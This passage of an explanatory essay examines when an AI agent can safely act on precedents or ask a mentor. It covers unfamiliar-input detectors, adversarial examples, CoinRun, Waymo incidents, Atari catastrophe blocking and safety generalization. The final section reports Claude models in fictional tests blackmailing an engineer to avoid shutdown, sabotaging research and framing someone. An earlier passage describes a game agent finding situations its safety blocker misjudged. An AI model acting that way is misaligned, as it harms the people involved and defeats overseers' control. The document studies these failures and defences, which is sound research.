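An agent needs a modest $L$, few dimensions and a distance it can calculate before it asks, all for the same encoding. The first two determine how many precedents it may need. To keep the added risk of any one mistake below $r$, the familiarity threshold has to be $r/L$, so the number of precedents for each action can be as high as roughly

$$\left(\frac{L\,D}{r}\right)^n$$

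in $n$ dimensions. With $L \times D = 10$ and $r = 0.001$, that is 10,000 precedents in one dimension, 100 million in two and a trillion in three. Halving $L$ halves the number in one dimension and divides it by eight in three.

Evidence about $L$ has to come from close to the points where the mentor switches actions, because the assumption is trivially true everywhere else. Showing that most small changes are harmless isn't enough, since the mentor presumably switches where the danger changes. The mentor also never takes the wrong action on purpose, so watching the mentor isn't enough, and somebody has to estimate what the other action would have done, for example with crash simulations or a physiological model of the drug.

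Braking for an obstacle on a straight road might pass these tests. Speed, distance and grip account for most of the danger, instruments can measure the first two fairly well, and engineers can use physics to calculate how quickly the risk grows when a car brakes late. For an assistant that carries out written requests, nobody has a comparable list of relevant features, let alone a limit on how much harm changing one word can do.

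## Detecting unfamiliar situations in practice

When nobody can list the features that matter, engineers usually let a neural network learn them from examples, and they judge similarity by what the network computes. This work is part of out-of-distribution detection, in which a detector scores how unfamiliar each input seems, and the system stops or asks for help when the score is above some threshold. The agent in the theory does much the same with its distance check. But that agent knows the exact distances, and local generalization ensures that a small distance means a small added risk, which a low detector score does not guarantee.

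### Nearest neighbours in a network's features

A network that classifies images turns the pixels into a new list of numbers at each layer. The last list before the answer contains the image's features. Two photographs of the same road can differ in every pixel and still have nearly the same features, so distances between features look more promising than distances between pixels for detecting unfamiliar images.

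*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a simple method of this kind:

1. Run the training images through the network and store the features of each one.
2. Divide each list of features by its length, so that every image becomes a point at distance 1 from the origin.
3. Do the same with the new image.
4. Measure the distance from the new point to its $k$th nearest stored point.
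5. If that distance is above a threshold, treat the image as unfamiliar.

Suppose a network has only two features, and three stored images lie at (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). A new image has features 5 and 12. Dividing them by their length, 13, gives the point (0.38, 0.92), whose distances from the stored points are 0.25, 0.53 and 1.11. With $k = 2$ the score is the second-smallest distance, 0.53, and a threshold of 0.4 marks the image as unfamiliar. With $k = 1$ the score would be 0.25 and the image would count as familiar. A larger $k$ prevents one odd training image from making everything around it count as familiar. The search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

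The agent in the theory looks for a similar past situation where the mentor took the action it now proposes, whereas this method accepts any nearby example, whatever action was taken in it. A car about to drive on could pass the test because its situation resembles ones where drivers braked. Engineers could fix this by storing the examples for each action separately.

The threshold is harder to reconcile with the theory. Researchers often set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. A system with a fixed store of examples would then keep asking for help on about 5% of ordinary inputs, or 50,000 times in a million steps, whereas in the theory the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero.

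### Confidence and ensembles

Other detectors use the network's output. A classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the labels it was trained on, and the simplest detector treats an input as unfamiliar if no label gets a large share. This method requires no stored examples.

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately and whose answers they average. If one network is 95% confident that an image shows a cat and another is 95% confident that it shows a dog, the average is about 50% for each, so disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. Engineers hope that the networks will agree on the kinds of input they saw often in training and disagree on others.

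*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these scores measures unfamiliarity. A large distance shows that an input has unusual features, and low confidence shows that it is unclear which known label fits. An unfamiliar input may have neither property.

### Different inputs with the same features

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector based on its features could recognize dogs as unfamiliar. They used a standard measure called AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. The detector scored 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

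The network only had to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, which didn't require learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. It gave many dogs much the same features as cats, so the distance between features can't separate those dogs from cats.

To see how much of the problem comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector never has. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder collections. They treat its error as the minimum for any detector that uses the same features. That claim is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might do better.

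A detector can also fail when its features capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because most of the features are irrelevant to that difference. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in the example they show, the combinations that worked best on one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, which illustrates Goodman's objection to similarity.

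### Confident errors

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must divide all its confidence between them, even if the picture shows an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may be very confident in one of the two labels.

Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, with confidence thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. Pictures of striped textures were detected no better than by guessing. Confidence can also be low on familiar kinds of photographs, because a photograph may show several objects, so that several labels are correct and none gets a large share of the probability. When Li and colleagues used confidence to distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones, AUROC was only about 0.6.

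The results for text were worse. A language model that classified 96.3% of its usual sentence pairs correctly accepted as familiar more than 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar collection and more than 92% from another. A rule that accepted 95% of all pairs at random would have done about as well. However, the first collection poses the same kind of task as the training data, so accepting its pairs need not lead to wrong answers.

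A subtler problem with ensembles is that separately trained networks tend to agree more as training data grows, even though the world contains just as many unfamiliar things. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a statistical method that serves the same purpose as an ensemble. Detection of unfamiliar images got worse as they added familiar training data.

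### Tiny changes that move the features

Features can also differ greatly between inputs that look identical. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of a million pixels, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. A person wouldn't notice if each pixel got brighter or darker by one level out of 255. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the feature shifts by about 0.004. But if somebody brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the rest, the changes add up and the feature shifts by 3.9, about a thousand times as much.

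Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum but share this weakness. In the best-known example, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, an invisible change to a picture of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

If such a change moves a familiar image away from all its precedents, the agent merely asks an unnecessary question. Moving a dangerous situation close to a harmless precedent is much worse. Ordinary camera noise is unlikely to line up with the weights in this way, so the main worry is an attacker. The theory's strongest guarantees hold even when an adversary chooses every input, but an agent that measures distance by features would lose that protection.

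### Attempts to repair the detectors

Li and colleagues also examined the usual proposals for improving detection:

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine distances with confidence | No consistent gain over using either alone |
| Train the network to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images | Better detection on most tests, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10% |
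| Add an "anything else" label | Worked only for things similar to the "anything else" examples in training |
| Use larger models and more data | Slow improvement, with more than 5% error left in the features of the largest model |

One network learned to label keyboards and porcupines, with an extra label for "anything else" that was trained on cups and skyscrapers. The network gave bottles and cans the extra label but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

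A more principled method models how likely each input is under the training data and treats improbable inputs as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues show with a small example why this can mislead even when the model is perfect. Familiar inputs are numbers spread around 0, and unfamiliar ones are spread equally widely around 2. Under a correct model of the familiar inputs, −2 and 2 are equally improbable, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Scoring by improbability gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while ranking the numbers from low to high gives 0.92. But choosing the better ranking requires knowing in advance on which side the unfamiliar inputs will appear.

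Li and colleagues conclude that developers should first decide whether they want a system to flag changed inputs or to handle them well. A hospital may want its software to work on images from a new scanner, not to reject them all. Detecting unfamiliar inputs also isn't quite the right goal for avoiding catastrophe, because the proof depends on how much harm the borrowed action could do, and whether an input comes from a new source is at best a rough guide to that. An image from a new scanner may be unlike any training image and still call for the usual treatment, while an ordinary image may lie just past the point where the doctor switches to a biopsy.

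### One missed detection in the proof

Suppose a delivery robot's network gives a patch of ice the same features as a puddle in an earlier precedent, where the mentor drove through. The mentor would stop at the ice, because driving onto it carries a 50% risk of sliding into traffic. The robot proposes to drive on, and because the feature distance to the puddle is 0, it doesn't ask the mentor for help.

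In the proof, the cost of this mistake has to satisfy

$$\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x')) \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; L\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the ice and $x'$ is the puddle. The first inequality is local generalization and the second is the distance check. If $\|x-x'\|$ is a distance that properly separates ice from water, the first can hold, but the second fails because the robot measured something else. If $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between features, the second holds but the first fails, since no value of $L$ makes $L \times 0$ as large as 0.5.

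The other steps of the proof still hold. The limit on wrong proposals doesn't involve distances, and the lemma that turns the product of payoffs into a sum is pure arithmetic. In the earlier example with a million steps, 32 mistakes and a threshold of 0.001, the bound on total extra risk was 0.032. If one of those mistakes is the ice, the total can reach 0.531. The limit on the number of queries also holds, since it applies equally to distances between features. The robot would therefore ask few questions and seem to be working well. It never observes its risks, so it can't notice the error.

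If a share $q$ of wrong proposals gets past the check in this way, and each can be fatal, the extra risk can grow by $q$ times the number of wrong proposals. To keep that increase below 1% with 32 wrong proposals, the detector can miss at most about one in 3,200. Over a trillion steps, the same settings allow 1,000 wrong proposals, so the limit falls to one in 100,000. The 60% that Li and colleagues measured isn't directly comparable, because most unfamiliar images wouldn't lead to a fatal action, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

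### Asking for help in CoinRun

An agent with an imperfect detector might still ask for help at roughly the right moments. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player runs and jumps through a level, earning a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for hitting a monster or running out of time.

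During training, the coin was always at the far right. Trinh and colleagues then moved it to a random place in each level. Agents trained in the usual way tend to jump over the coin and run on to the right-hand wall, because going right and getting the coin had always led to the same place. The agent still plays skilfully but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

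The mentor was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. When the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the action for that step. Trinh and colleagues used 1,000 levels to test each way of deciding when to ask, and compared the rewards at equal rates of asking.

The first experiments used five signals based on the agent's confidence in its actions. With one signal, for instance, the agent asked when its confidence in its top-ranked action was low, and with another it asked when its confidence was spread over many actions. The thresholds were set from values recorded during training, and a stricter threshold made the agent ask more often. With all five signals, the agent earned more than it did by never asking, even when it asked very rarely. The results did not differ significantly between signals.

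However, the agent mostly asked for help too late. It rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin, the one thing that clearly differed from training. It made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. In CoinRun the mentor can sometimes still complete the level from there, but asking for help after an irreparable mistake can't undo it.

Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector called Deep-SVDD, which learns what normal observations look like and scores others by how much they differ. They tested it on the raw image and on the agent's internal features. It barely beat the confidence signals when given raw images, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels. It did clearly better with internal features, but the agent asked for help throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin.

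None of the methods beat asking at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than one using confidence, and about as well as one using Deep-SVDD. Random questions probably helped because many of them came early, before the agent had passed the coin. The agent in the theory also asks at random, but mainly to learn the mentor's policy. The CoinRun agent didn't learn from the answers, so the experiment tested only when it asked.

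Trinh and colleagues showed that much better timing was possible by training two further systems to decide when to ask. They trained these systems on levels with misplaced coins, which wouldn't be possible with situations nobody had foreseen. Both did far better than any of the other methods, and even better than the mentor playing alone. The system given the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had apparently learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were and where the agent tended to jump over them.

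Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features didn't represent the coin at all. As with the cats and dogs, training hadn't required the network to represent the difference that later mattered. If so, no detector that relies on those features can identify a misplaced coin.

The result comes from a single game and one training algorithm, and a small change in training can prevent the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that the agent learned to find coins anywhere when they varied the coin's position within just the last fifth of the level. But they knew in advance that the coin's position would change.

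### When every car asks at once

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs the nearest thing to a mentor arrangement on public roads. When a car is uncertain about a situation, human "fleet response" agents answer questions about it (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at around the same time that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

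SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, describes more serious problems in its account of a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

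The cars seem to have correctly detected an unusual situation and requested help. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

The theory doesn't cover this kind of failure. It limits how many questions one agent asks over a whole run, and it assumes that the mentor answers each one immediately. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 1,500 cars each ask one question every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. On average, 12 or 13 operators are busy, so a staff of 20 is enough. Now suppose that in a blackout, each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. Keeping up would take 300 operators, and with only 20, each car would wait about 70 minutes per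 answer. Yet eight hours of such demand would add only about 2% to the year's questions, so the failure would barely show in the average rate of asking.

The theory also assumes that asking is as safe as letting the mentor act. But a car that waits for an answer in the middle of a junction endangers the people in an ambulance behind it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some stalled cars blocked each other, so operators may have had to move them in a particular order, which answering each car's question separately doesn't account for.

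Transfer between similar situations could have reduced the load, since dark junctions are much alike. If all the cars had shared a store of precedents, a few hundred answers might have covered most of the 7,000 crossings. Waymo is taking a step in this direction by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should mean fewer questions, but it also makes safety depend more on the cars' own judgment of which junctions are ordinary.

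### When a car doesn't ask

More operators can't help with a danger the car fails to recognize. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs announcing that a ramp was closed. On one day in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

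According to Waymo, the cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Only the first is a failure of detection. In the second case, a car may have the relevant information and still choose a bad action, which even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity might not prevent.

In June, Waymo updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had already entered one. This help can limit the damage, but it comes after the mistake, like the questions at the wall in CoinRun.

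The problem came back in the autumn, when *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* attributes the order partly to three cars that had entered an active closure near Burlingame, and partly to one that appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 cars. By the end of November, its only fix was to keep them off freeways.

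Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that none of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused a collision or an injury. Waymo says that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But a fleet with a good average record can still have serious failures in particular situations, especially when every car runs similar software. A human driver who misreads a row of cones makes one error, whereas seven Waymo cars made the same error on one day. The chance of catastrophe across a fleet therefore depends on how often a confusing closure appears and how many cars pass it before somebody intervenes.

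The second November recall involved a collision at a junction. A car followed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Because the car's sensors missed information it needed, a distance check is little more help here than with the wet floor that the delivery robot's sensors missed.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways. To show with 95% confidence that a car misses fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 test closures without a miss, and these would have to be representative of the closures the cars will meet later.

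## Whether safety learned in a few cases carries over in trained systems

A self-driving car that responds correctly at 3,000 test road closures can still go wrong at the next one, for either of two reasons. The new closure may look like the earlier ones but be more dangerous, so the usual response no longer works. Or it may be the same in every way that matters, but the car responds differently, perhaps because the cones are a different colour.

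A designer who wants to rely on a few lessons therefore needs two claims to be true:

- **Similar situations carry similar risks.** This is a claim about the task, and local generalization is a precise version of it.
- **The trained model treats similar situations alike.** This is a claim about the model, and it can be false even if the task is as well-behaved as anyone could wish.

The theory has to assume only the claim about the task, not one about the agent's behaviour, because the distance check lets the agent act alone only when it has a nearby precedent for the same action. An ordinary neural network has no list of precedents, and its weights alone determine how it responds to a slightly different input.

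The two claims also need different experiments. To test the claim about the task, researchers have to try the old action in the new situation and measure the harm. To test the claim about the model, they can change the situation in ways that leave the right action the same, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Experiments on trained systems mostly test the claim about the model. The researchers usually decide what counts as a catastrophe, so they already know that the danger carries over.

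### Blocking disasters in Atari games

In an early example, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a video game without causing a single catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame, blocked any catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. A neural network, the "Blocker", then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

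Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so Saunders and colleagues chose an outcome to forbid in each game:

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

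Without any oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

In Pong, 120 examples of attempted catastrophes were enough to train the Blocker. It also worked perfectly on agents it had never seen, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But the network had to learn only one feature, because moving down near the bottom of the screen is forbidden wherever the ball is.

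Road Runner was harder. The player controls a bird that dies if a coyote touches it, and agents tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, where points are easier to get. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it.

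The coyote was just as deadly in the corner as elsewhere, so the claim about the task held, but the claim about the model failed, presumably because the corner looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The agent also earned points for dying, so training pushed it to find situations that the Blocker misjudged. In the theory, agents that ask a mentor face less of this pressure because the guarantees already allow for an adversary.

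Mistakes in the human answers caused some of the deaths. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20, to one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight. Even so, at one death per 10,000 frames, an agent has only about an even chance of surviving 7,000 frames.

### Forgetting, and the cost of rare dangers

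Saunders and colleagues also tried punishing the agent for catastrophes without blocking them. Ideally the agent would learn to stop after causing a few, but it never stopped in any of the three games.

In Pong they traced the problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier while it learns other things. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted a forbidden move in about 1.2% of episodes while it kept learning. When they switched learning off and made the agent always take its top-ranked action, the rate fell to zero. When the agent always took its top-ranked action but kept learning, the rate was 7.9%. The probability it gave to a forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

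The claim about the model fails in an extreme way here, since the agent treated even the same situation differently at different points in its training. An agent that stores a list of precedents can't forget what it learned in this way.

A small number of dangerous examples can also take a long time to collect. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

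where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophe examples the Blocker needs and $\rho$ is the number of observations per example. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The cost was low because an untrained agent blunders towards the forbidden zone all the time. An agent that already mostly avoided it would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms where a player can walk off a ledge, they expected at least a year of watching.

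Every forbidden outcome in these experiments was "locally avoidable", meaning that a different action at the last moment could prevent it. In many real accidents the critical error comes much earlier, so a classifier that detects only imminent danger would be too late to prevent the accident.

### The same dangers in new layouts

The Blocker worked in the game where it was trained. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos et al., 2019) tested whether agents would avoid familiar dangers in places they hadn't seen. OATML (2019), the Oxford research group behind the study, gives the example of a hot oven, which people know not to touch even in an unfamiliar room. The agent can learn about such dangers in a simulator, where burning itself does no harm, but must then apply the lesson elsewhere without further training.

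The first experiments used gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves from square to square. Each agent trained on a limited number of layouts and then faced new ones. The rules, including which kinds of square were dangerous, stayed the same. Ordinary agents still caused catastrophes in the new layouts, even after playing almost perfectly on 1,000 training layouts, according to the workshop version by Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019).

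Two fairly simple changes, along with similar modifications, reduced catastrophes significantly but didn't eliminate them. One was to use an ensemble, so that a single network's odd output on an unfamiliar layout mattered less. The other was to add a classifier that recognized dangerous actions, much like the Blocker.

Kenton and colleagues also tried similar methods in CoinRun, the platform game from the mentor experiments, but these did not significantly reduce catastrophes. A likely reason is that the dangers are less local. A badly timed jump in CoinRun can make a collision inevitable some steps before it happens, whereas a wrong move in a gridworld leads straight into the danger. Disagreement between the networks did help predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a few steps, which could be useful for deciding when to call a person.

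These experiments test only the claim about the model, and the conditions are favourable because the designers guaranteed that the danger was the same and the agents had thousands of chances to experience it. A failure under these conditions shows that excellent performance in training is poor evidence of safety in new surroundings, but it does not count against local generalization.

### Why safe behaviour may be harder to extend

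In the game experiments only the surroundings changed, but many current agents also get a new task each time, such as a new destination or a new written request. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that part of the difficulty of carrying safety over to new tasks comes from safety itself, not from poor training methods.

Slutzky and colleagues consider a student that imitates a teacher on some tasks and then has to do others. The student can learn almost everything from a few demonstrations if the teacher's behaviour changes only slightly from one task to the next, but if it changes a lot, the student has more room for error on tasks that fall between the demonstrated ones. They argue that a teacher's behaviour often changes faster from task to task when the teacher takes safety into account.

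They prove this for a standard problem in control theory. A system has a state $x_t$, which is its deviation from where it should be, and the controller applies a correction $u_t$. The next state is

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a disturbance and $A$, $B$ and $D$ are fixed matrices. Each step costs $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$. The matrix $R$ is a fixed price for corrections, and $Q$ determines how bad each kind of deviation is. The task is the choice of $Q$.

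The best controller multiplies the current state by a matrix $K(Q)$. The "unsafe" teacher uses the $K(Q)$ that is best on average when the disturbances are random. The safe teacher uses the one that does best against the worst possible disturbances of a given total size. The question is how fast $K$ changes as the task changes, measured by its Lipschitz constant:

$$\text{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \ne Q_2} \frac{\|K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\|_F}{\|Q_1-Q_2\|_F}.$$

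The norm treats the entries of a matrix as coordinates and takes the ordinary straight-line distance.

Slutzky and colleagues first prove an upper limit on this constant for the unsafe teacher. For the safe teacher they look at tasks that split into separate one-dimensional problems, which have explicit solutions, and calculate how steeply one of those solutions rises. Combining the two gives

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

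Here $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a state, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how well the extremes of $A$, $B$ and $R$ line up. The fraction can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. The proof also assumes that deviations die out quickly on their own and that the matrices are symmetric and commute.

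### A controller for one temperature

A one-dimensional case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a machine's temperature is $x_t$ degrees from its target. At each step 80% of the deviation disappears by itself, the controller removes a share $k$ of it, and a disturbance adds $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = (0.2 - k)\,x_t + w_t.$$

Let the cost per step be $qx_t^2 + (kx_t)^2$, so $q$ is the task. The worst disturbance is a steady push $w$ in one direction. The deviation then settles at $w/(0.8+k)$, and the cost per step is

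$$w^2\,\frac{q+k^2}{(0.8+k)^2}.$$

This is lowest at $k = 1.25q$, as long as $q$ is at most 0.16. When $q$ doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, the safe controller's $k$ rises from 0.0625 to 0.125, while the best $k$ for random disturbances rises only from about 0.010 to 0.019. Random deviations mostly vanish on their own, so correcting them is hardly worth the effort. A steady push keeps renewing the deviation, so the size of the penalty on deviations matters much more.

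The Lipschitz constants in this example are 1.25 and about 0.21, which differ by a factor of about 6. The theorem guarantees a factor of only 0.83, so its bound is far from tight here. In simulations with randomly chosen four-dimensional systems, Slutzky and colleagues consistently found a larger constant for the safe teacher, even where the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

But even when the best controller changes quickly from task to task, borrowing one from a similar task is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose an agent meets a task with $q = 0.1$ and uses the safe controller for $q = 0.05$. It corrects only half as strongly as it should, but by the formula above its worst-case cost rises by only about 3%, because the cost is nearly flat around its minimum. Local generalization limits the cost of borrowing an action, whereas the theorem is about how much the best action changes. The theorem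 is therefore a reason to doubt that a student will reproduce safe behaviour on new tasks, but it barely affects the claim about the task.

### Imitating safe and unsafe teachers

Slutzky and colleagues then trained students in three settings and measured how far the students' outputs were from the teacher's. The units differ between settings, so these distances can be compared only within a setting.

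| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, perfect training | Safe | 0 | 1,266 |
| | Unsafe | 0 | 14 |
| Linear control, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden areas | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe, copes with disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Office software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
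| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the quadcopter setting, a small neural network had to fly to a given position. Each new task was a different target position, and the forbidden areas were a fixed set of cubes. The safe teachers either flew around the cubes or steered to withstand the worst gusts. On new targets, errors were about six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with the unsafe one.

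The office software was a customer database that the student operated through a simulated web browser to carry out tasks such as creating an account with a specified name and email address. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules in its instructions. For example, the rules required it to tell the user before saving personal information and to warn about an invalid email address. The student was Meta's LLaMA-3.2 with one billion parameters. Its error rose by 57% on new tasks when the teacher was safe, and by 7% when the teacher was unsafe.

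The safe teachers may make larger corrections, which would inflate absolute measures of error. This probably explains only a little of the gap in linear control. With limited data, the safe student's error was 1.6 times the unsafe student's on training tasks but about 120 times on new tasks.

A more serious problem is that a large imitation error does not necessarily mean a large risk. Slutzky and colleagues chose this measure because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable, which makes rewards hard to compare. Suppose the safe quadcopter teacher flies left around a cube for one target and right around it for another target nearby. A student that picks the wrong side has a large error but is safe, while one that blends the two routes has a smaller error and flies into the cube. The agent in the theory avoids blending because it always copies one whole action that the mentor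 took, but networks that output numbers such as rotor thrusts can blend actions.

All three settings therefore test the claim about the model. The evidence that imitation of safe behaviour carries over less well is strong for linear control and the quadcopter, but weaker for language models, because the student model was tiny by current standards and the experiments cover only imitation. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution, which is again the problem of finding a good encoding, but for tasks as well as situations.

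### Training Claude on near copies of a test

Companies that train large language models have faced the same problem in practice. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out.

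They first generated thousands of dilemmas much like the test, kept the responses in which the AI resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Next they used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting. They then tried a quite different kind of data, conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI has no opportunity to misbehave itself.

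| Training data | Amount (tokens, roughly word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

The test covers blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, and the figures are averages over the three. Even 3% is high when the goal is to avoid catastrophe. If each dilemma carried an independent 3% risk, a model would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving.

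Training on the near copies reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such near copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this kind of training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

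Training on the advice data gave better audit results, although the data was less like the test by any surface measure. In the last step of preparing this data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training, so the lack of resemblance can't be what helped. The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered more than how similar the examples looked.

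### A change of name

In one experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name from Claude to randomly chosen names in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. The model committed sabotage significantly more often under the other names, even though the sabotage was just as harmful.

They suspect that the model treats such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and draws on what it learned about AIs from science fiction. To change those expectations, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios. A large set of these documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later training by trial and error. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little, even though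 the model never needed the tools.

A company ran these experiments on its own models, mostly older or smaller ones. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work. They also don't regard a score of 0% on the test as a guarantee, because other scenarios might still provoke harmful behaviour.

Anthropic's later experience has been mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment from a team that investigates why Claude misbehaves. It fits the results for near copies better than those for the advice data.

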